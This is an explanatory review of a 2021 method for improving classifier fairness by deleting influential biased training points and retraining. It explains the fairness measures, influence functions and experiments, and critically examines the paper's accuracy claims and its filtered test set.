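# Removing Biased Training Data for Fairness and Accuracy: The 2021 Method of Sahil Verma, Michael Ernst and René Just

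## The problem the paper addresses and the measures it uses

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into categories, such as loan applicants a bank should accept and those it should refuse. When the past cases include unfair decisions, the classifier tends to repeat them. Each past case is a training point, which consists of a person's features and the decision or outcome recorded for them. In *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, Verma, Ernst and Just (2021) propose finding the training points that contribute most to a model treating similar people differently, removing them, and training the model again on the rest. They claim that the retrained model discriminates less and is more accurate than a model trained on all the data, whereas most earlier researchers had expected greater fairness to reduce accuracy.

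All three authors worked at the University of Washington in Seattle, Sahil Verma as a doctoral student. Verma and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 5 February 2021 and have not revised it there. No conference or journal version seems to exist. DBLP, a large computer science bibliography, listed only the preprint version on its page *Sahil Verma 0003* as of 28 November 2025. Verma's CV gives a venue for most of the other papers it lists but none for this one. The paper's first page still has the blank ISBN from an Association for Computing Machinery template, so the authors probably intended to submit it to one of the association's conferences. They state that their code and experimental scripts are open source.

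### How past decisions bias a model

Training adjusts a model until its predictions match the recorded decisions as closely as possible, whether those decisions were sound or prejudiced. If loan officers refused black applicants whom they would have accepted if white, then race helps to predict the recorded decisions, and the model will use it. Race is a sensitive attribute here, meaning a feature that should not affect the decision. Deleting the race column may not help much, because the model can often use features that correlate with race, such as postcode.

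Verma and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias, using definitions from Wick, Panda and Tristan's *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). Label bias means that the recorded decision was itself unfair. Wick and colleagues write *y* for the label in the data and *z* for the label a decision-maker would have given if they had ignored the sensitive attribute. Under label bias, *y* and *z* differ. Verma and colleagues illustrate this with an invented table of seven past loan decisions, with income and wealth on a scale from 0 to 1. A black applicant with an income of 0.9 and wealth of 0.7 did not get a loan, while white applicants with incomes of 0.8 and 1.0 and much less wealth got one. Another black applicant with a high income also got a loan, so the table shows one bad decision rather than a blanket rule against black applicants.

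Selection bias can arise even when every recorded decision was fair, because the sample creates a false link between group and outcome. Suppose a bank accepts 60% of men and 60% of women, all on good grounds, but trains its model on a single year's files. In that year, most of the women happened to apply through a branch that refinanced failing businesses, and the branch rightly refused most of them. If the files don't record the type of loan, the model uses sex as a proxy for it and learns to rate women as bad risks.

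Real data can suffer from both kinds of bias. Wick and colleagues discuss the COMPAS records, which cover people in one Florida county whom the authorities scored in 2013 and 2014 for their risk of reoffending. Local policing and the choice of period shaped who got into the sample. The label for reoffending covers only two years and is accurate only if the police catch every offender. Verma and colleagues use these records in their experiments. They delete suspect training points instead of reversing the recorded decisions because an analyst usually cannot tell which kind of bias lies behind a suspect point, and reversing a correct label would make it false. They also conjecture that some training points are more biased than the rest. This is plausible if a bank has a few prejudiced loan officers, but less so if every officer marked every black applicant down a little, because the bias would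 then not be confined to a small set of rows.

### Two measures of discrimination

The first measure compares individuals. A similar pair consists of two people who match, or nearly match, on every feature except the sensitive attribute. The similarity threshold, λ, fixes how far apart their other features may be, and a λ of 0 means that they must be identical. If the model gives the two people different predictions, they form a discriminatory pair. Individual discrimination is the share of such pairs:

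Individual discrimination = 100% × (number of discriminatory pairs) ÷ (number of similar pairs)

The second measure compares groups. Let *f* = 1 stand for a favourable prediction, such as a loan, and let A and B be the two groups:

Statistical disparity = | Pr(*f* = 1 given A) − Pr(*f* = 1 given B) |

Statistical disparity can be large even when individual discrimination is zero. Suppose ten men and ten women apply to a bank that lends to anyone earning over 50,000. Eight of the men and three of the women earn more than that, so the acceptance rates are 80% and 30%, a statistical disparity of 50 percentage points. Changing the sex on an application never changes the decision, so individual discrimination is zero when λ is 0.

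If the bank now lowers the income threshold for women to 30,000 and five more women qualify, both groups have an acceptance rate of 80% and the disparity disappears. But a man and a woman who both earn 40,000 now get different decisions. The measured rate of individual discrimination depends on the pool of similar pairs as well as on the model. It is 20% if the pool spreads incomes evenly between 0 and 100,000, and 25% if the pool uses the incomes of the twenty actual applicants and the two refused men earn less than 30,000.

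Which of the bank's two rules is fairer depends on why the women earn less. A lower bar is easier to defend if their incomes reflect past discrimination than if income is the best guide to repayment. This fits the argument of *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that the two kinds of fairness seem to conflict because people don't state their assumptions or their reasons for using each measure.

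Both measures also have rough counterparts in US law. Individual discrimination measures something close to disparate treatment, which means using a sensitive attribute as a basis for a decision. Statistical disparity is one way to measure disparate impact, which means that a selection process has widely different outcomes for different groups even though it appears neutral (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014, *Certifying and removing disparate impact*).

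In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) applied both ideas to a simple classifier trained on the German credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. The classifier predicted a good credit score for 81% of married or divorced men and 75% of married or divorced women, a disparity of 6 percentage points. When they copied each applicant and switched only the sex, the prediction changed in 8.8% of cases, and in none after they retrained the model without the features for sex.

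### Why the authors put individual fairness first

The principle behind the first measure comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who hold that a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task at hand. In their formal version the classifier *M* gives each person a probability for each outcome. With *d* as a distance between people and *D* as a distance between probabilities, they require for every two people *x* and *y* that

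*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Under the condition of Dwork and colleagues, two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may differ by at most 5 percentage points in their chance of a loan. Verma and colleagues use a cruder version, with yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities and a threshold, λ, instead of a graded distance. This causes few problems when λ is 0. When λ is above 0, any sharp cut-off produces discriminatory pairs. For example, if a bank lends only to applicants with at least 50,000, an accepted applicant with 50,100 and a refused one with 49,900 count as a discriminatory pair, even though sex and race played no part. The condition of Dwork and colleagues would require the chance of a loan to rise gradually around the cut-off.

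Verma and colleagues defend their preference mostly by objecting to what the alternatives require. Most group measures compare predictions with true outcomes, which nobody has before the model goes into use. Causal measures need a diagram of which features influence which, and the team regards such a diagram as an untestable assumption. Statistical disparity needs neither, but they consider it unsuitable for cases such as criminal justice, where the true rates differ between groups.

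Equal acceptance rates can also hide bad treatment. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best of them. Verma and Rubin imagine a lender that accepts men and women at the same rate, but picks the men at random and accepts only the women with the most savings.

Comparing similar people avoids these problems. Verma and colleagues think it also matches common intuition and, if the comparison leaves out sensitive attributes, anti-discrimination law. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues require any notion of individual fairness to provide finite evidence of each failure to be fair. Comparing similar people meets this requirement because one discriminatory pair is enough evidence. Still, Verma and colleagues consider both kinds of fairness desirable and call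 the choice of which to prioritize a policy and political decision.

However, someone has to decide who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues call justifying their distance measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, with the public free to dispute it. According to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), defining an agreed measure of similarity would already require solving a hard problem in fairness. Fleisher (2021) goes further in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, arguing that the approach can only be one tool among several, not a definition of fairness, because it needs moral judgments before it can start.

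The choice of distance measure also affects how many violations are found. When Verma and Rubin measured distance by age alone, a gap of five years produced no violations in the German credit data, while a gap of 25 years produced violations for 6.7% of applicants. Researchers have since tried to avoid leaving this choice to the modeller. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers judge the outcomes of supposedly similar pairs, to infer whether a feature such as race belongs in the comparison. Obtaining the measure is still the bottleneck for individual fairness, according to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026).

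Verma and colleagues use a fixed rule to decide who counts as similar. In one set of experiments, two people are similar if all their non-sensitive features are identical. In the other, their categorical features must be identical and their numerical ones within 10% of each other. The rule is easy to apply and leaves little room for an expert's prejudice, but it is still a choice. It gives a gap in age the same weight as a gap in income. It also misses discrimination by proxy. If postcode is a feature, a black and a white applicant from different neighbourhoods never form a similar pair, so a model that penalises applicants from the black neighbourhood can still have a discrimination score of zero.

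The framework of Dwork and colleagues allows the distance between individuals to take group membership into account, but the rule of Verma and colleagues does not. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the most talented members of a minority go into engineering and the most talented members of the majority go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for talent in finance then picks the wrong minority candidates.

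### Three points of intervention and six rival methods

Researchers can try to make a model fairer at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training itself, for example by adding a penalty for unfair predictions to the error it minimises. Post-processing corrects a trained model's inputs or outputs. Verma and colleagues warn that post-processing may be illegal under disparate treatment law, since it uses the sensitive attribute directly to alter predictions. Their own pre-processing method removes some training points but, unlike most pre-processing methods, does not change the features or labels of the rest.

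Verma, Ernst and Just say they compare their method with seven previous approaches, but one of these is an ordinary model trained on the full data. Of the other six, five are pre-processing methods and one is in-processing. They say the other techniques target statistical disparity, so comparing the methods on individual discrimination measures most of them against a goal that their inventors did not set.

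The simplest competing method is column removal, which only removes the sensitive attribute from the features. Feldman and colleagues' method, disparate impact removal, also edits the remaining features. It shifts their values until both groups have the same distribution, while keeping each person's rank within their own group. For example, a woman with the median income for women ends up with the same adjusted income as a man with the median income for men. Verma and colleagues apply this method at full strength.

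Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised the next two methods, which both begin by ranking people by their predicted chance of a favourable decision. Massaging relabels the highest-ranked refused members of the disadvantaged group as accepted, and the same number of the lowest-ranked accepted members of the other group as refused, until the acceptance rates match. Preferential sampling reaches the same balance without changing labels, by duplicating some borderline training points and dropping others. It is the closest of the six methods to deletion, though it picks points by group, label and rank rather than by how much each one contributes to unfair predictions.

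Learning fair representations, a method by Richard Zemel and colleagues, replaces each person's features with a description of how closely the person resembles a set of learned prototypes. It fits the prototypes so that this description still helps to predict the outcome but reveals as little as possible about the person's group. Adversarial debiasing, the in-processing method, changes the training and leaves the data as it is. A second network learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's predictions, and the training pushes the classifier towards predictions that don't reveal that attribute.

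## How the method finds and deletes training points

The method has two algorithms. Algorithm 1 ranks the training points by how much they contribute to unfair predictions. Algorithm 2 deletes points from the top of the ranking and retrains the model until individual discrimination stops falling. The user supplies the training data, the sensitive attribute, a similarity threshold λ and a way to train the model. The method needs the sensitive attribute to find unfair predictions, but a bank, for example, could still leave race out when it trains its final model on the reduced data.

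### Generating similar pairs

Algorithm 1 starts from a model trained on all the data and generates 100 similar pairs for every training point, so a dataset of 30,000 people yields 3 million pairs. Verma, Ernst and Just call the number 100 arbitrary, though a larger pool gives a more precise estimate of discrimination. To make a pair when λ is 0, the algorithm picks a random value for each feature from the values that the training data allow, then copies that person and switches the sensitive attribute in the copy. In the loan example, it might generate a white applicant with an income of 0.9 and wealth of 0.5, and a black applicant with the same income and wealth. When λ is above 0, it makes two counterparts for each generated person and varies their numerical features within the 10% limit.

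The team modelled this procedure on Themis, a 2017 tool by Sainyam Galhotra, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou that tests software for discrimination. Inventing people helps because a real dataset may contain few pairs of people who match on everything except race or sex.

Verma and colleagues concede that the invented people may be unrealistic. If the algorithm picks sex and college separately, it can produce a man who graduated from a women's college, though very few such men exist. Their other example is a basketball coach suspected of ethnic bias. Bolivian men are 160 cm tall on average and Bosnian men 184 cm, so random combinations of height and ethnicity won't resemble the players who try out for the team. Selecting real people would avoid this, but it requires large samples of the population, which they did not have. They leave the problem to future work.

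The method uses the same pairs to measure discrimination and to choose which training points to delete, so unrealistic pairs affect both. The training data contain few or no cases like those in unrealistic pairs, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. If many of the discriminatory pairs are unrealistic, the method may delete training points because of how the model treats people who will never apply.

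### Choosing which person the model treated unfairly

The algorithm then discards every pair whose members get the same prediction. In the loan example, this leaves 181 of the 700 similar pairs, an individual discrimination of 26%. The model accepts one applicant and refuses the other in each of these discriminatory pairs, so the algorithm needs a rule for which prediction to count as unfair.

The rule uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the outcome it predicts. Whichever person's prediction has the lower confidence counts as the one treated unfairly. Suppose the model accepts a white applicant with a probability of 0.9 and refuses an otherwise identical black applicant with a probability of 0.55. The refusal counts as unfair. If the probabilities are reversed, the acceptance counts as unfair, because the white applicant got an undeserved loan.

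Verma and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic and do not test it separately. The rule is plausible because a less confident prediction is closer to the point where the model would change its answer, so a smaller change to the training data should make the two predictions agree. But the prediction that is easier to change may not be the wrong one. A strongly biased model might refuse a well-qualified black applicant with a confidence of 0.9 and accept her white counterpart with a confidence of only 0.6. Under this rule, the method would treat the acceptance as the wrong decision and search for the training points that supported it. Deleting those points could make the treatment equal by causing the model to refuse both applicants.

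### Ranking training points by influence

Algorithm 1 now has a set of predictions that it counts as unfair, and it ranks the training points by their contribution to them. The direct way to measure a point's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the predictions change, but this takes a separate training run for every point. An influence function estimates the result from the existing model. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give their formula as

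*I*(*z*, *z*ₜₑₛₜ) = −∇*L*(*z*ₜₑₛₜ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *z* is a training point, and *z*ₜₑₛₜ is the case whose prediction the user wants to explain.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for a case moves away from the case's label.
- ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. It has one entry for each of the model's parameters, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.
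- ᵀ turns the first gradient from a column into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
- *H* is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts a point's pull on the parameters into an estimate of how far they would move.

The result estimates how fast the loss on *z*ₜₑₛₜ would change if *z* had slightly more weight in training. It is negative when *z* supports the prediction and positive when *z* works against it. Removing one of *n* training points is roughly the same as reducing its weight by 1/*n*, which changes the loss by about −*I*/*n*. For example, if a model has one parameter, gradients of 0.6 and 0.5, and an *H* of 2, the influence is −0.15. With 100 training points, removing *z* would raise the loss on *z*ₜₑₛₜ by about 0.0015.

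In this method *z*ₜₑₛₜ is an invented person with no true outcome, so the label is the model's own unfair prediction. A training point contributes to the unfairness if removing it would raise the loss on this label, making the model less likely to repeat the prediction. The points with the most negative values should therefore be ranked first. Verma and colleagues do not specify the sign, and they refer the reader to Koh and Liang instead of giving the steps of the ranking function. But they expect that removing the top-ranked points gives the best chance of changing the unfair predictions, which implies this order.

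Each training point's score is its average influence over all the unfair predictions. The averaging adds little computation, because a program can average the gradients of the unfair predictions first and multiply the result by *H*⁻¹ once. For each training point, it then only has to compute the gradient and do one simple multiplication.

Verma and colleagues hypothesise that the ranking orders training points from most to least biased. The formula measures a point's effect on certain predictions, not whether the decision recorded for that point was fair, so the hypothesis does not follow from it.

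### How accurate the influence estimates are

The formula's derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, can meet both conditions, but the neural networks with two hidden layers that Verma and colleagues used do not. A neural network's loss can have many low points, and training often stops before reaching any of them. *H* may then have no usable inverse, so researchers replace it with an approximation that always has one.

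In their review, Zhu and Cangelosi cite studies from 2020 and 2022 in which influence estimates for neural networks differed from the results of retraining. They attribute the differences to the shape of the loss, the random starting parameters and the way training proceeds, but add that the estimates may still correlate with other measures of a training point's effect. Koh and Liang write in their summary that the estimates can still be informative for non-convex models, even though the theory does not hold for them.

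Even for convex models, the estimates can be poor. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) trained logistic regression models to classify images, sounds and emails, then compared the predicted effects of removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training points with the real effects. The standard formula typically underestimated the effect, especially when the model had about as many parameters as training points, or more. They also planted wrongly labelled pictures in a training set, such as a car labelled as a truck. Such pictures are closely analogous to unfair loan decisions, and the formula again tended to underestimate the effect of removing them.

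To correct the formula's underestimates, Rubinstein and Hopkins propose raising some points' scores by a larger proportion than others, which can change the ranking. For logistic regression, they divide each score by 1 − *h*, where *h* is larger for points with unusual features. This raises a score by 11% when *h* is 0.1 and doubles it when *h* is 0.5. They did not test neural networks trained from scratch, where the errors could be larger or smaller.

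Some of the datasets in the 2021 paper are small enough for this problem to arise. The German credit dataset has 800 training points. The networks that Verma and colleagues trained on it have about 480 to 1,080 parameters if each of the 20 features takes one input, and more if each category has its own input.

### Deleting points and retraining

Algorithm 2 deletes the top 1% of the ranking, retrains the same kind of model on the rest and measures the new model's individual discrimination. If discrimination has fallen, the algorithm tries deleting the top 2%, then the top 3%, and so on. When discrimination does not fall, it stops and returns the dataset from the previous step, or the full dataset if this happens on the first deletion.

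The user can change how many points the method deletes at each step. In the loan example, which has only seven rows, Verma, Ernst and Just delete one row at a time. The table shows the invented decisions and each row's rank.

| Row | Income | Wealth | Race | Decision | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | White | Loan | 4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Black | No loan | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | White | Loan | 3 |
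| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Black | No loan | 5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | White | No loan | 7 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Black | No loan | 6 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Black | Loan | 2 |

Deleting row 2 reduces the number of discriminatory pairs from 181 to 1, or 0.14% of the 700 similar pairs. Deleting row 7 as well raises that share to 16%, so the algorithm stops and returns the data with only row 2 deleted.

The table suggests why. Without row 2, the model can predict every decision from income without using race, because everyone with an income of at least 0.8 got a loan and everyone with 0.5 or less did not. Removing row 7 as well leaves two black applicants, both refused, and three white applicants, two of them accepted, so race helps to predict the decisions again.

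Row 7 ranks second, though nothing about it looks biased. The applicant is black, has the joint highest income and more wealth than all but one of the others, and got the loan. Verma and colleagues read the ranking as an order of bias, which would make row 7 the second most biased decision. A more likely explanation is that sound decisions can also support unfair predictions. For instance, if some of the 181 unfair predictions are acceptances, row 7 may rank high because its acceptance supported them. A bank investigating its loan officers therefore could not assume that the top-ranked decisions were prejudiced.

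In this example the stopping rule keeps row 7 from being deleted, but the same rule can end the search too early. If deleting 2% of the points gives slightly more discrimination than deleting 1%, the algorithm never tries 3%, which might be better than either. In the loan example, it never tries deleting rows 2 and 3 while keeping row 7.

The search can also stop by chance, because Algorithm 2 as written generates a new pool of pairs after each deletion, whereas the loan example uses the same 700 pairs throughout. With pools of 700 pairs and a true discrimination rate of 26%, the measured rate would typically vary by 1 or 2 percentage points from pool to pool. The much larger pools for real datasets reduce this variation, but when discrimination is close to zero, a few pairs can still determine whether the algorithm continues. Keeping the same pool, or looking a few steps ahead before stopping,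 would make the search less likely to stop by chance.

The algorithm also ranks the points only once, using the model trained on all the data, although each deletion changes the model. In *Add-Remove-or-Relabel*, Richardson, Sattigeri and colleagues (2023) warn that influence estimates assume small changes and can be badly wrong for large groups of points. They compared a single round of changes with repeated rounds, retraining a logistic regression model and recalculating the scores each time. Repeated rounds brought the disparity between groups close to zero more consistently, but the single round often needed fewer changes and left the model more accurate. It is therefore unclear whether ranking the points again would have improved Verma and colleagues' results. Richardson and colleagues also found that the best share of points to remove differed substantially between datasets and fairness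 measures, which supports searching for the right amount, as Algorithm 2 does, over fixing a percentage in advance.

### Deleting instead of relabelling

Verma and colleagues delete points instead of relabelling them because the bias may come from how the sample was selected rather than from the recorded decisions. Relabelling can also put a false decision into the data by reversing a correct one. Relabelling row 7, for example, would record that the bank refused a black applicant with the joint highest income, which is the kind of decision the method is meant to remove. Deleting the row also does harm, as the rise to 16% shows, but it doesn't add a false decision.

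Richardson and colleagues compared removing training points with reversing their labels on the COMPAS records, a set of law school records and the Adult data, which are US census records from 1994. For both options, they used influence scores to find the points that widened the gap between groups. They judged removal the best choice overall for users who are free to change their data, though the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the dataset. They used only group measures, such as statistical disparity, so the comparison does not show which option reduces individual discrimination more. They also noted that some organisations have rules against deleting data and others have too little data to spare any.

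### Whether the method is a black-box method

Verma and colleagues call their method "black-box", meaning that it needs only a function that trains the model and one that makes predictions. They conclude that a user could remove bias from a company's proprietary model without seeing inside it, as long as they had its training data. Generating pairs, deleting points, retraining and measuring discrimination do need only those two functions. The confidence rule also needs the model to report probabilities. The influence formula needs access to the model's parameters and loss to calculate the gradients and second derivatives.

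It is unclear how Verma and colleagues computed influence. Their code would show this, but the paper calls it open source without giving an address, and the university web page where they offer the paper for download doesn't link to it either. They trained all the neural networks in their experiments themselves, so they could have used the gradients directly. The experiments do not show that the method works on a model whose parameters are hidden.

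One way to keep the black-box claim is to retrain the model without each training point in turn, which requires only the two functions. The Adult data provide about 36,000 training points, so if each training run took ten seconds, a single ranking would take more than four days. Algorithm 2 needs about a hundred runs at most. The user might also have to repeat each run many times and average the results, because removing one point may change a neural network less than starting the training from different random parameters does.

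An option that needs less computation is to train a substitute, such as a logistic regression model, on the same data and calculate each point's influence on the substitute. This adds one quick training run and a Hessian small enough to invert exactly. But the ranking then reflects how the substitute uses the data, and the hidden model may rely on combinations of features that the substitute cannot represent. This would do limited damage because Algorithm 2 still retrains and measures the hidden model after each deletion. A poor ranking could lead the algorithm to delete the wrong points or stop too soon, but it would not make the model look fairer than it is.

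Richardson and colleagues tested an estimator that needs neither the model's parameters nor its training data. It scores new cases by how much the gap between groups would change if each case counted for slightly more. None of their strategies consistently reduced the gap using these scores, but strategies using exact scores from a logistic regression model did reduce it. The researchers had more success when they trained a separate model on the exact scores to predict the influence of new cases, but someone with access to the original model must first supply those scores. The test is only indirect evidence about Verma and colleagues' method, because users of that method have the training data and can retrain the model.

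## The experiments and the claim of higher accuracy

Verma and colleagues tested the method in eight experiments on six datasets. They used the Adult income data twice, with sex and then race as the sensitive attribute. They also used the COMPAS records twice, first to predict who reoffended and then to predict whom the COMPAS risk-scoring software had rated likely to reoffend.

| Dataset | Rows | Sensitive attribute | Outcome to predict |
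|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 45,222 | Sex | Income of at least $50,000 |
| Adult income | 43,131 | Race | Income of at least $50,000 |
| German credit | 1,000 | Sex | Creditworthiness |
| Student | 649 | Sex | Exam score of at least 11 |
| Recidivism | 6,150 | Race | Actual reoffending |
| Recidivism | 6,150 | Race | COMPAS's prediction |
| Credit default | 30,000 | Sex | Creditworthiness |
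| Salary | 52 | Sex | Salary of at least $23,719 |

Every model was a neural network with two hidden layers. For each experiment the team trained 240 models, one for every combination of three sizes for the first layer, two sizes for the second, two batch sizes (how many training points the network processes between updates) and 20 random shuffles of the data. They trained on the first 80% of rows in each shuffle and tested on the last 20%. They repeated this for every competing method except adversarial debiasing, which they ran only 20 times, giving it fewer chances to produce a good model.

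Verma and colleagues measured the accuracy of all the methods on what they call the debiased test set. To make it, they deleted from the full test data every point that any of their own method's 240 runs had removed from its training data.

### Average results

The table gives the averages over the eight experiments. For each method and experiment, it uses whichever of the 240 models has the least individual discrimination.

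| | Untreated | Column removal | Verma and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **λ = 0** | | | |
| Individual discrimination | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 85% | 87% |
| Statistical disparity | 21% | 13% | 13% |
| **λ above 0** | | | |
| Individual discrimination | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.65% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 80% | 91% |
| Statistical disparity | 18% | 11% | 12% |

When λ is 0, the two people in a similar pair differ only in the sensitive attribute, so a model without that column receives the same inputs for both and makes the same prediction. Column removal therefore always scores 0%, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. This score does not capture the effect of proxies such as postcode. Statistical disparity can reflect that effect, and it still averaged 13 percentage points after column removal, though real differences between the groups may explain part of that.

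When λ is above 0, the numerical features of a pair can also differ by up to 10%, and column removal no longer scores zero. Its model doesn't have sex or race as inputs, so the remaining discriminatory pairs are ones that happen to fall on either side of a cut-off. The method's lower average comes mostly from the Student, Credit default and Salary data, where it leaves fewer discriminatory pairs than column removal. But in the two Adult experiments, which initially had the most discrimination, column removal leaves less than 0.003% and the method more than 0.6%.

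The way the team chose the models also affects the comparison. When several models tied for the least discrimination, the team reported the most accurate one. At λ = 0 all 240 column-removal models tie at zero, so the 85% is the best accuracy column removal achieved in any run. The 81% for the untreated models is the accuracy of whichever one discriminated least. The most accurate untreated models average 84%, so comparing the most accurate models from each approach reduces column removal's advantage from four points to one.

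Verma and colleagues' method does better when the user picks the most accurate model instead. Its accuracy then averages 93% at λ = 0, against 84% for the untreated models and 85% for column removal, and its individual discrimination is only 0.0016%. They also plot the results of all 240 runs and find that the method usually varies less between settings than its competitors, which would let a user get a good model in fewer attempts.

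### Claims that the detailed results contradict

Verma and colleagues write in their list of contributions that the method always reduces statistical disparity. It does so on average, but in their results for the least discriminating models at λ = 0, disparity rises in three of the eight experiments: from 1.6% to 9.8% on German credit, from 15% to 25% on Student and from 21% to 25% on actual reoffending. They also write that the method's accuracy in these results is always the best or within three percentage points of the best, but on Credit default it is 80%, five points below adversarial debiasing.

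Verma, Ernst and Just conclude that, of the eight techniques, only theirs improves accuracy, individual discrimination and statistical disparity, whichever of the three the user optimises. If they mean in every experiment, their own method doesn't improve all three either. If they mean on average, column removal improves all three too, both at λ = 0 and at λ > 0.

The claim that the method outperforms seven previous approaches, including the untreated model, needs similar qualification. Column removal ties with the method on discrimination at λ = 0. When λ is above 0, learning fair representations has the lowest discrimination, at 0.24%, though its accuracy is only 75%. The comparison may also have disadvantaged disparate impact removal. On the Adult data with sex as the sensitive attribute, individual discrimination was 19% with or without that technique, which suggests that sex was still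 one of the model's features.

The method's main advantage over column removal is therefore its accuracy, especially the 11-point lead when λ is above 0. Most of that lead comes from the two recidivism experiments, where the method scores 100% and 99%. Without those two experiments, average accuracy is 85% for the untreated models, 86% for column removal and 88% for the method.

### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

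A gain in accuracy is surprising because a fairness requirement restricts which predictions a model may make. The best model that meets the requirement cannot fit the recorded labels better than the best model overall. But if the labels or the sample are biased, the model that fits them best may not make the best decisions.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness requirement can recover the most accurate classifier when the training data are biased. In one of their examples, even the best classifier is wrong about a third of the people it assesses. Suppose it would accept 300 members of a disadvantaged group, of whom 200 are qualified and 100 are not. If the training data include all the unqualified people but only a third of the qualified ones, they contain 100 unqualified and about 67 qualified people. A model that minimises its errors on these data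 will reject all 300.

Blum and Stangl's remedy requires the model to accept the same share of qualified people in both groups. If the model refused everyone in the disadvantaged group, it would then also have to refuse all the qualified people in the other group, which would cause far more errors. Their proof assumes unlimited data and two groups with the same share of qualified people and the same error rate. It also assumes that the labels are not too noisy and that the advantaged group is large enough. It does not cover deleting training points or comparing similar individuals.

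Wick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They treated the reoffending labels in the COMPAS records as correct, used them to generate biased labels, and trained classifiers on the biased labels. The fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than an ordinary classifier when scored against the biased labels. They did better when scored against the original labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more bias.

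This result depended on test data in which both groups reoffended at the same rate, which is not true of the real records. When Wick and colleagues tested on data without equalized rates, fairness at first reduced accuracy and improved it only once the added bias was large. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and reports that giving some training points more weight corrected selection bias but not label bias.

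Verma and colleagues believe they are the first to show the gain in accuracy on real datasets with ordinary supervised training. Wick and colleagues knew the correct labels because they had added the bias themselves, and Blum and Stangl define accuracy by the true distribution of people and outcomes. Verma and colleagues used real data, so they needed another way to decide which labels to trust.

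### The debiased test set

Verma, Ernst and Just argue for filtering the test data because a user wants a model that performs well on fair decisions, not one that reproduces unfair ones. They take this argument from Wick and colleagues, who criticise researchers for assuming that labels are biased when designing a method and then treating the same labels as correct when evaluating it.

The criticism is sound, and biased labels can be seriously misleading. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes tests of software that marks which pixels of a picture belong to an object. On a set of celebrity photographs, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the apparent performance gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, but the gap measured against clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. Other researchers also want to evaluate models on unbiased data. *Overcoming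 Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) recommends removing bias from the data before measuring either fairness or accuracy, and *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) aims to predict unbiased labels after training on biased ones.

The argument applies better to some of the eight experiments than to others. A COMPAS prediction can be unfair in the way a loan decision can. But the label in the Adult data records whether someone earned at least $50,000, so a model that predicts a woman earned that much when she didn't is wrong, even if discrimination explains her lower pay.

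Verma and colleagues also argue that nothing leaks from the training data to the test data. Only runs that had a point in their training data can delete it from a model's test data, so the model's own run never does. This rules out ordinary leakage, in which a model is trained on the answers to its test. But every run uses the same procedure, so other runs will tend to delete the same kinds of points from a model's test data as its own run deleted from its training data. The procedure being tested therefore also determines which answers count as correct.

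A made-up example shows how this can make a worse model look better. Suppose a bank's test data include 100 high earners, of whom it accepted 80 and refused 20 because they had poor repayment records. An untreated model refuses 12 of those 20 and 3 of the other 80, so it agrees with the bank in 89 cases. Suppose the method deletes refusals like these from the training data, and the new model accepts all 100 high earners. It agrees with the bank in 80 cases. If the filter also deletes the 20 refusals from the test data, the new model scores 80 out of 80 and the untreated one 77 out of 80.

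The team's own figures show that the filter affects the scores. λ is not used to train the untreated models, but it affects which points the method deletes and therefore which people remain in the test set. The untreated models with the smallest statistical disparity have the same reported disparities in both sets of experiments, so they are probably the same models. Yet on the Adult data with race as the sensitive attribute, their accuracy is 84% with one filter and 79% with the other. On COMPAS's predictions, it is 72% and 66%.

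Verma and colleagues don't say how many points they deleted, but a rough calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a wide range. Each point is in the training data in about 16 of the 20 shuffles, so about 192 of the 240 runs could delete it. If every run deleted 1% of its training points, independently of the others, a point would have a 0.99¹⁹² chance, or about 15%, of never being deleted, and the filter would remove about 85% of the test data. If all the runs deleted the same 1%, the filter would remove only about 1%. At that deletion rate, the true figure is probably in between, because the runs apply one procedure to overlapping data. A large loss could distort the scores, because the method picks points for their effect on the model's predictions rather than at random.

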